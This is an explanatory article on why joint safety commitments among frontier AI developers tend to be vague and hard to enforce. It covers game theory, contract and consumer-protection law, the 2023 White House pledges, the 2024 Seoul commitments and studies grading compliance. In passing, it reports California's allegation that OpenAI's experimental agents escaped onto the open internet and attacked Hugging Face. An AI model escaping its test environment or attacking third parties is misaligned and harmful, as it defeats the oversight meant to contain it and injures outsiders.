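# Joint safety commitments between competing frontier AI developers, and why they stay vague

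## What a joint safety commitment is and what could make it bind

A joint safety commitment is a safety promise that two or more competing artificial intelligence (AI) developers make in one text or under one arrangement. The most relevant companies here are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The group changes as companies catch up or fall behind. Four civil-society groups sued the "Frontier AI Companies" in a California court in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Other lists include Amazon and Microsoft.

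Most of these promises concern the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe, by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or by acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Since 2023, the developers have made joint promises about these risks in several forms.

The best-known form of joint safety commitment is the public pledge. Companies sign and publish a short text, usually at a government's invitation, as seven did at the White House in July 2023. They can also sign a private contract with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include most of the large American developers, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. However, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how it works. In mutual testing, each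 company runs its own safety tests on the other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with models they had already released. A standards body writes rules for its members to follow, and a Standards Authority for Frontier AI is now being planned. Finally, companies may choose to sign a code backed by a statute and a regulator.

Felstead adds rarer arrangements, including shared computing power for safety work and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a set threshold. Agreements to pause are legally difficult because antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back a product.

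A promise's form is a poor guide to how firmly it binds. A contract can be too vague for a court to enforce, and a company can be sued over a pledge that everyone describes as voluntary.

### Why rivals promise together

Any company has its own reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model for hidden faults. Many of the people an AI system could harm never bought it. And a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has less incentive than it should to prevent the very worst outcomes.

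Competition makes this worse. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs too. Once everyone has cut, the companies are in roughly the same order as before, but their products are riskier. Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem, in which all would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. They use "cooperating" to mean only maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so the companies can still compete on everything else.

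An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to take costly precautions. The numbers represent how well each company does, in arbitrary units.

| | B takes precautions | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| A takes precautions | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A skips them | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B takes precautions, A gets 3 by taking them too and 4 by skipping them. If B skips them, A gets 0 by taking them and 1 by skipping them. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had taken precautions.

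More trust between developers A and B would not help them. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking precautions. Taking precautions is then worth 3*p* to A, and skipping them is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, so skipping is worth 1 more however much A trusts B.

A joint promise changes nothing in this game unless breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a company that skips the precaution incurs a penalty *F* if somebody proves the breach, and the chance of proof is *c*. The average penalty for skipping is then *c* × *F*. Skipping stops being the better choice once this reaches 1, where the company is indifferent. With a chance of 0.8, a penalty of 1.25 is enough. With a chance of 0.2, the penalty has to be 5, which is more than the 4 a company could earn by cheating.

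Vague wording can lower that chance even when everybody knows what the company did, because nobody can show that it was a breach. Askell and colleagues made the related point that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no "bright line" between keeping and breaking it, and so nothing definite for the other side to respond to.

Unlike the companies in the example, real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats this year may lose its rivals' cooperation next year. That threat can deter cheating as a fine would, but only if the rivals can recognise the cheating. Askell and colleagues also noted that very rapid progress would make the game more like a single round, with less time for anyone to retaliate. Their whole analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, which they acknowledged might not exist.

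An accident at one company could also hurt the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares their position with that of nuclear operators, who all suffer when one plant has an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Fear of such an accident gives each company less reason to skip safety work, but each still gains by leaving the others to protect the industry's reputation.

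Developers reason this way too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October 2026 share-offering document as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but that its other proposals for pacing development had to cover the whole industry. The same concern appears in the safety frameworks, in which each company sets out which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". In general, a competitor clause lets a company relax a safeguard, or makes its promise conditional, depending on what rivals do. This protects the careful company from ending up with the 0 in the table, but it also makes a breach harder to prove, because an outsider must also establish what the rivals were doing.

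### Six questions to put to a text

Six questions about a commitment's wording give a fair idea of how easily anyone could prove a breach: who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when they must do it, who checks, and what happens after a breach. Here are two invented promises about testing.

The vague one: "We will work towards appropriate testing of our most advanced models and share relevant findings where possible."

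An exact joint safety commitment could read, "Before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, each signatory shall give the laboratory named in Annex A thirty days' access to the model. The signatory shall pay $100 million into a common research fund for each release for which the laboratory has not certified that access."

| Question | Vague promise | Exact promise |
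|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "We" | Each signatory |
| What must they do? | "Work towards" testing; share what they find relevant | Give the named laboratory thirty days' access |
| What triggers it? | Having a model among "our most advanced" | The release of a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| By when? | No date | Before release |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The laboratory, by certifying access |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | $100 million per release |

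Suppose a company spends one afternoon testing its newest model, keeps the results to itself and releases the model the next day. Under the vague promise, it can defend each step by saying that it was working towards testing, that an afternoon seemed appropriate and that sharing the results was not possible. Under the exact promise, whether it complied depends only on how much computing went into the model and whether a certificate exists.

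A promise can be exact without being strict, though. A company could keep the exact promise and still release a model after the laboratory finds something alarming, or build a dangerous model with less computing than the trigger requires. The six questions show whether anyone could tell that a company had broken its promise, but not whether the promise was worth making.

A number can make a commitment look more precise than it is. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but the charter doesn't specify who estimates that chance or who decides which projects are safety-conscious. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points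 out that the commitment has no goalposts, a more basic problem than the one raised by critics who worry that OpenAI will move them.

### Contracts and definite terms

When two developers sign a contract, either can ask a court to enforce it, provided the court can tell what they agreed to. Open Casebook's *Indefiniteness* reprints a 1981 New York case about a clause that failed this test. A shop's five-year lease let the tenant renew "at annual rentals to be agreed upon". The landlord asked for $900 a month, while the tenant's appraiser put the fair rent at $545.41. The tenant asked the court to set a reasonable rent, but it refused because that would have meant writing a bargain the parties had never made.

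The judges added that the lease didn't have to state a rent. A method for calculating one, or a reference to an outside standard, would have been enough. According to NYU Law course notes, the general American test is whether the terms give a basis for finding a breach and choosing a remedy. Courts are reluctant to strike down contracts on this ground, and the Commercial Division Blog (2017) quotes the New York rule that striking down a contract as indefinite is "at best a last resort". But they still do it. In New York Courts' *Teutul v Teutul*, the judges held an option involving the motorcycle company Orange County Choppers unenforceable.

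By the same reasoning, a duty to run "such tests as the parties may later agree" looks much like the missing rent, while a duty to test against a named body's published standard would probably be definite enough to enforce. Even an enforceable contract may go unenforced, because ordinarily only the companies that signed it can sue, and they may prefer not to sue each other. A pledge made to the public usually gives nobody a contract claim.

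### Misleading consumers and investors

A promise that fails as a contract can still mislead people, which is a separate legal wrong. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission polices misleading statements to consumers, using a test set out in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses. The agency treats claims that significantly involve safety as material, but it generally does not pursue "puffing", which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

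The law firm Kelley Drye applied this test to AI pledges days after the White House event of July 2023. Its *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the agency could enforce them, since it had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules on transferring Europeans' data. The firm conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left leeway, but said the agency looks at the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, not at how a contracts lawyer would parse the text. That argument is reasonable but has had little testing in court because, as the firm also admitted, most of the agency's privacy cases ended in settlements. More recently, the agency has focused on a different AI issue. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological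 Manipulation* (2026), it proposed in July 2026 to use the same three-part test against companies that secretly steer their models' answers.

California is now testing the theory on safety assurances. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's experimental AI agents got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming robust monitoring and secure test environments. No court has yet ruled on those allegations. They concern one company's own assurances, but the same reasoning would apply to a statement signed by several companies.

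Investors have a similar protection, and it matters more as developers sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder who later sues over a safety statement will have to overcome cases like *Singh v. Cigna Corporation* (FindLaw), which a federal appeals court decided in 2019. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules and expected to spend "significant resources" on doing so. Regulators then sent it more than 75 notices for compliance failures and suspended new Medicare enrolments. The shareholders still lost, because the court considered the company's ethics code "a textbook example of 'puffery'" and its other statements too tentative and generic for a reasonable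 investor to rely on.

The judges contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a manufacturer in China whose prospectus had described pollution-control equipment and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. Investors could sue over that description because it was specific, which gives company lawyers an obvious reason to prefer general wording like Cigna's. A developer risks little by saying "We devote significant resources to safety", but a plaintiff can check a claim such as "A team monitors every training run around the clock".

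### Statute and reputation

A legislature can set the penalty that a commitment lacks, and can require companies to keep the safety promises they publish. The European Union and California have both taken steps toward this. Where no statute applies and a promise is too vague for a court to enforce, a company that breaks it risks only its reputation with customers, employees, governments and rivals.

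Before anyone can hold a developer to a commitment, they have to find out whether the developer has kept it. Anthropic keeps a public page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. This gives outsiders some information, but the company is assessing itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the 2023 and 2024 pledges and the companies' safety frameworks more broadly, arguing that the developers design the commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria, and that there is no forum in which they must justify a safety decision.

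Other industries have had mixed results with policing themselves. Askell and colleagues compared the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and which most observers consider more successful. They suggested that the nuclear body may do better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible start on something similar for AI, with "a very long way to go".

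## The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility for the risks of AI. The companies asked for a second meeting, about cybersecurity. On 21 July, the same four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta announced eight joint promises at the White House, which published the full text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Unlike the nuclear industry's inspection body, this arrangement had no regulator backing it.

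Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's company xAI was not among the signatories, and FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had ever asked it to join (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

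The administration presented the promises as a stopgap, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Biden said on the day they were announced that new laws and oversight would have to follow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*.

### What the companies promised

In shortened form, the companies promised to:

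1. Have people inside and outside the company "red-team" their models, which means deliberately trying to make them do harm.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the files that hold a trained model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report faults.
5. Help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example by watermarking them.
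6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what people should use them for.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The original follows each of these headlines with a paragraph of detail, whose wording is sometimes firmer than the headline's. Here are the answers to the six questions for the promises on testing, weights and information sharing.

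| Question | Testing | Protecting weights | Sharing risk information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each signatory | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What must they do? | Develop a "red-teaming regime" that draws on independent experts | Limit access, watch for insider threats, store weights in an "appropriately secure environment" | "Work toward" sharing; "establish or join a forum or mechanism" |
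| What triggers it? | "Major public releases" of models within scope | Holding unreleased weights of a model within scope | Nothing in particular |
| By when? | No time in the promise itself | No date | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The only fairly exact part of the testing promise is its list of risks to examine. The list covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models' use of tools and physical systems, their ability to copy themselves, and harms to society such as discrimination. But companies promised only to give these risks "significant attention", and they choose the outside experts themselves. The White House told the public that testing would happen before release, but that timing appears in the introduction to the July text, not in the numbered promise. The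 promise doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and no company promised to hold a model back if the tests went badly.

The companies agreed to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". An inspector could check that by comparing the list of people with access against their jobs. The rest of the commitment is looser. It requires an insider-threat programme "consistent with" the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects all its secrets badly can protect its weights badly and still comply. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprint of a New York Times report, pointed out that companies would want to protect this property anyway. They may still spend too little on protecting it, since a stolen model could hurt many people besides its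 owner.

The words "work toward" weaken the promise to share information, as they did in the invented vague promise. Companies commit definitely only to setting up or joining a forum for safety standards, which "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new dangers. A company could therefore join, attend every meeting and reveal nothing without breaking its promise. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, loosened this further by making the forum's exchanges subject to "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The exception for privacy law is understandable, but the one for contracts is stranger because a company writes its own, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer could reduce what it has to share.

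### Which models, and for how long

Where the July text mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. These parts of the text therefore did not cover any model already on sale, or a new model that only equalled GPT-4, even if the new model could help someone build a weapon just as well.

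A second problem is that the word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every later flagship model, because almost all of them beat GPT-4. If it means the day of release, they cover only models that take the overall lead, and a company in second place could keep releasing models indefinitely without being required to test them.

In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models "overall more powerful" than the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". This improved coverage of companies behind the frontier, since each now had to test its own next flagship. It still left out smaller models with new and dangerous skills, such as a specialised biology model, which might be more dangerous than the flagship without being more powerful overall. Neither version included a way to measure which of two models is more powerful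 overall.

The companies "intend" the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The commitments set no end date or procedure for leaving, and they name nobody to decide when a regulation is similar enough. The European Union and California now regulate some of the same matters. Under this wording, a company could argue that those laws have ended its promises, and a critic could equally argue that only a federal law would.

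### How Wang and colleagues scored the signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the sixteen companies kept their promises. The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the paper supplies its own definitions. It breaks the eight promises into 30 excerpts, two to seven per promise, and turns each excerpt into a yes-or-no indicator with its own criteria. For instance, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To meet that indicator, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

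The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports. They read each company's main documents and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

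The remaining 117 disagreements were between two people who used the same text, criteria and documents but still differed about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreements partly to uneven documentation and partly to ambiguity in the promises.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These five companies and OpenAI were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. The other ten companies averaged 41%.

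The promise to mark AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, because companies that made no such content, including Anthropic, received full marks for it. Without that promise, the overall average falls to about 47%.

Weight security had the lowest average score, which the paper reports as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the conference version's results. The higher figure includes the full three points that the detailed table gives Palantir, for a total of 11 out of a possible 48. Without them, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%. Ten or eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, depending on which figure is right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points.

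### What a score from public documents can show

A zero on this scale means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep details of how they protect their model weights secret. Wang and colleagues accepted this but thought companies could reveal more without harm, since for each weight-security indicator at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

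A point is also weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because it rests on the company's own account. A company that describes an access-control system gets credit whether or not the system works. The scores are a good measure of how much an outsider could learn about a company's compliance at the end of 2024. For the average signatory, an outsider could find evidence of compliance with about half of what it had promised.

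The study also found that companies graded themselves generously. Meta said it had met the information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce credited itself for paying outsiders to find faults but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The more exact promises did not generally score higher, so the detailed results give no sign that exact wording made companies more likely to keep their word. The labels in the middle column are rough judgements about the wording, and the counts come from Wang and colleagues.

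| Promise | Wording | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Establish or join a forum on safety standards | Exact | 16 |
| Limit access to weights to staff who need it | Exact | 4 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | Fairly exact | 2 |
| Cover all the listed risks in red-teaming | Fairly exact | 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Protect children | Vague | 11 |
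| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | Vague | 0 |

Differences in effort probably explain some of this. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government standards agency had set up. Joining a consortium is much easier than restructuring access to model weights. The scoring method also matters, because the researchers gave credit on vague promises for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

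The comparison cannot show whether companies kept the exact promises better than the vague ones, because the vague ones were easier to satisfy and two of the exact ones concerned security measures that companies prefer not to describe. Still, an inspector with access to a company's records could check whether it runs an insider-threat programme far more easily than whether it has done enough to "advance" safety research.

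### After the change of administration

Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, won the November 2024 presidential election. FedScoop then asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stand by their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements about responsible AI or working with the new government but did not answer the question.

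Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025. This didn't directly affect the promises, which companies had made independently of the order, and Wang and colleagues noted that nobody had undone them. But the administration that had asked for the promises, and had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, had left office.

In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 promises from the web page where it tracked its commitments. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that a separate Biden-era pledge, on sexual abuse images, was still there. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the change was unintentional. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he said, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Clark's public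 assurance may matter more than the web page did under the Federal Trade Commission's deception test, because it describes current conduct.

By July 2026, that page matched Anthropic's practices mainly to other pledges, including a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. The notes beside the testing and security practices do not cite the 2023 text. This is not evidence that Anthropic has withdrawn from it, because the later documents cover many of the same topics and a company that follows them may have little reason to cite the older one.

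The US government moved to separate arrangements with individual companies. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus from safety evaluation toward standards and work with industry. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would hand over new models for security tests before releasing them. This was more exact than any promise in the 2023 text, since it specified who would test the models and when. The department's page about the deal later disappeared, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* found no public explanation from the government or the companies.

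### Did the promises change anything?

Supporters can point first to government policy. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the executive order of October 2023 as building on the commitments. The administration consulted twenty other governments, including those of Japan and Kenya, while drafting the commitments, and some of the same companies signed the Seoul commitments a year later. It is plausible that the 2023 commitments influenced these later policies, though the executive order lasted only about fifteen months.

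MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories after a year. According to FedScoop's summary, it found progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, watermarking and research into risks to society, but more still to do on public reporting and on channels for outsiders to report faults. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress, and Anthropic built its tracking page. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, and were the only two companies to earn the point for sharing information with government.

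It is hard to know which of these things the companies would have done anyway. Experts told the New York Times in July 2023 that the promises already matched what the companies were doing, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprint called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator". Nobody recorded what each company was doing just before it signed, so there is no baseline to compare with what it did afterwards. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average in the Wang study, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Wang and colleagues thought the gap was more likely due to the first group's business already suiting the promises than to its signing earlier. They recommended that future signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show what they had changed.

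Critics also suspected a political motive. The New York Times report described the promises as partly an effort by the companies to forestall or shape legislation. It is hard to tell whether any such effort worked, because Congress was far from agreement on AI rules before the companies signed, and the report said the promises would probably do little to slow legislation. Several supporters shared the critics' main worry. CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) quoted Paul Scharre, a director there, who called the promises "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. They have not yet done so at the federal level.

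On this evidence, the promises probably did more for disclosure than for safety practice. They gave outsiders a public list to hold companies to. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, used it in December 2024 when writing to signatories to ask for progress statements (Brennan Center, 2025). The Midas Project used it to catch Anthropic's deletion, and Wang and colleagues used it to build their 30 indicators. All three uses depended on the White House having published the text. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration had drafted a new voluntary framework for vetting frontier models and planned to show it only to the companies that might take part.

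## The 2024 Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own limits

A second joint text, after the White House promises, came out of a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In it, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Unlike the White House text, it also committed them not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

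Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no other Chinese company signed at the summit, though a separate Chinese initiative produced very similar promises. Days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.ai from China had also signed, bringing the total to twenty.

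### The text

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One long sentence repeats the eight White House promises almost word for word, so xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and the other newcomers made them too. Eight numbered paragraphs deal with severe risks. In the first six, companies promise to assess the risks (I), set thresholds (II), explain their safeguards (III), decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV), keep improving all of this (V), and give staff the responsibility and resources to carry it out (VI). The last two concern openness, but they let companies withhold sensitive commercial information and require them only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

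The commitments cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The White House promises had left out new models that only matched them. The Seoul commitments still don't cover a specialised biology model, and a company slightly behind the leaders can argue that they don't apply to it because it has no frontier model.

Here is how three of the promises answer the six questions.

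| Question | Publish a framework | Stay below the thresholds | Explain changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each signatory | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What must they do? | Publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" | Not develop or deploy the model | Give public updates, with reasons |
| What triggers it? | Signing | Safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds | A change in the company's approach |
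| By when? | The Paris summit | No date | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody named, but anyone can look | The company | Nobody named, but anyone can compare versions |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The companies promised to publish their frameworks by a deadline, and an outsider can check in minutes whether they did. Their promise to stop is far more important, but almost everything in it depends on what each company writes in its own framework.

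### How each company fills in the promise

The signatory makes every decision that gives the promise to stop its content:

1. **Which risks count.** The paragraphs refer to "severe risks" and, unlike the White House text, give no list.
2. **Where the threshold lies.** A company may base it on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or "other relevant risk factors". It should get input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".
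3. **Which tests to run.** It should consider results from outside evaluators, again "as appropriate".
4. **Which safeguards to use.** It need only set out how it will identify them and put them in place.
5. **Whether the safeguards are enough.** Development can go on if the company itself assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.
6. **Whether to change any of this.** Companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided that they give their reasons in public.

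Paragraph IV contains the promise to stop, so a company could argue that the last of these decisions lets it drop even that promise, as long as it explains why.

Companies can make different decisions about the same model and all keep the Seoul commitments. Suppose three companies build a model that raises the share of biology graduates who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to 25%. Company A has set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, so it must add safeguards or shelve the model. Company B has set its threshold at the point where most graduates succeed, so it can release the model immediately. Company C counts only the danger its model adds to what rivals already sell, and it can also release the model because a rival already sells something similar.

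The headline points of the UK government's press release put it more simply, stating that companies had committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The text of the commitments lets each company decide how much mitigation is sufficient.

There were decent reasons to leave these decisions open. The signatories cited "the evolving state of the science", and a year later their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, was still finding thresholds hard to set. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that the skills that make a model useful to biologists may also lower the barriers to creating a biological threat. Two governments would probably have struggled to get sixteen companies from six countries to agree on one threshold. The text does include one requirement about quality, in a footnote: "It should be possible to assess whether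 thresholds have been breached."

### Who published a framework

Unlike the White House promises, the Seoul commitments have a baseline, because a May 2024 forum post, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, recorded, paragraph by paragraph, which companies already complied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had thresholds, but the post found that no other signatory had "done anything in this direction".

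The watchdog Midas Project released its assessment on 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris summit opened. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, summarises the Midas Project's tracker and reports that six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

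xAI is the clearest case of lateness. It had a draft out on the day the summit opened and did not issue its next full revision until August.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Ten of the twelve were original signatories: the three that already had frameworks, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, places IBM and Samsung between the companies with frameworks and those without. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai had published nothing. The total was still twelve in September 2026,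 when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these documents for *Silent Revision*.

More than a year and a half after the deadline, about four in ten signatories had not properly kept the easiest promise in the text, and they faced no consequences. But the number of companies with a framework rose from three to twelve, and seven of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework at the start produced one. This is better evidence of an effect than there is for the White House promises. The coming European and Californian rules on frameworks gave companies another reason to write them, and probably explain part of the later activity.

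### How reviewers graded the frameworks

In February 2025, the Midas Project gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. It found every company's thresholds vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledged that these standards are harsh for a field a few years old, so they also calculated what a company would score by adopting the best practice among its peers on each criterion. That score was 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on immature science, because competitors had already promised the missing measures.

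Companies' scores for stating how much risk they would accept were among the lowest. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, so a careful company whose document lacked detail would score badly.

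The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies, including some that never signed. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and asked a panel of seven outside experts to grade it, without fixed weights. These were the grades for safety frameworks:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade |
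|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Among the four companies without a framework, the two that signed did no better than the two that didn't.

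### One risk in three frameworks

Help with biological weapons is a good test of how far the frameworks differ, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat it as a severe risk.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "High": enough help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Until February 2026, significant help to people with basic technical training; the company now argues its case in Risk Reports | A "critical capability level": enough "uplift" to an attacker to risk severe harm |
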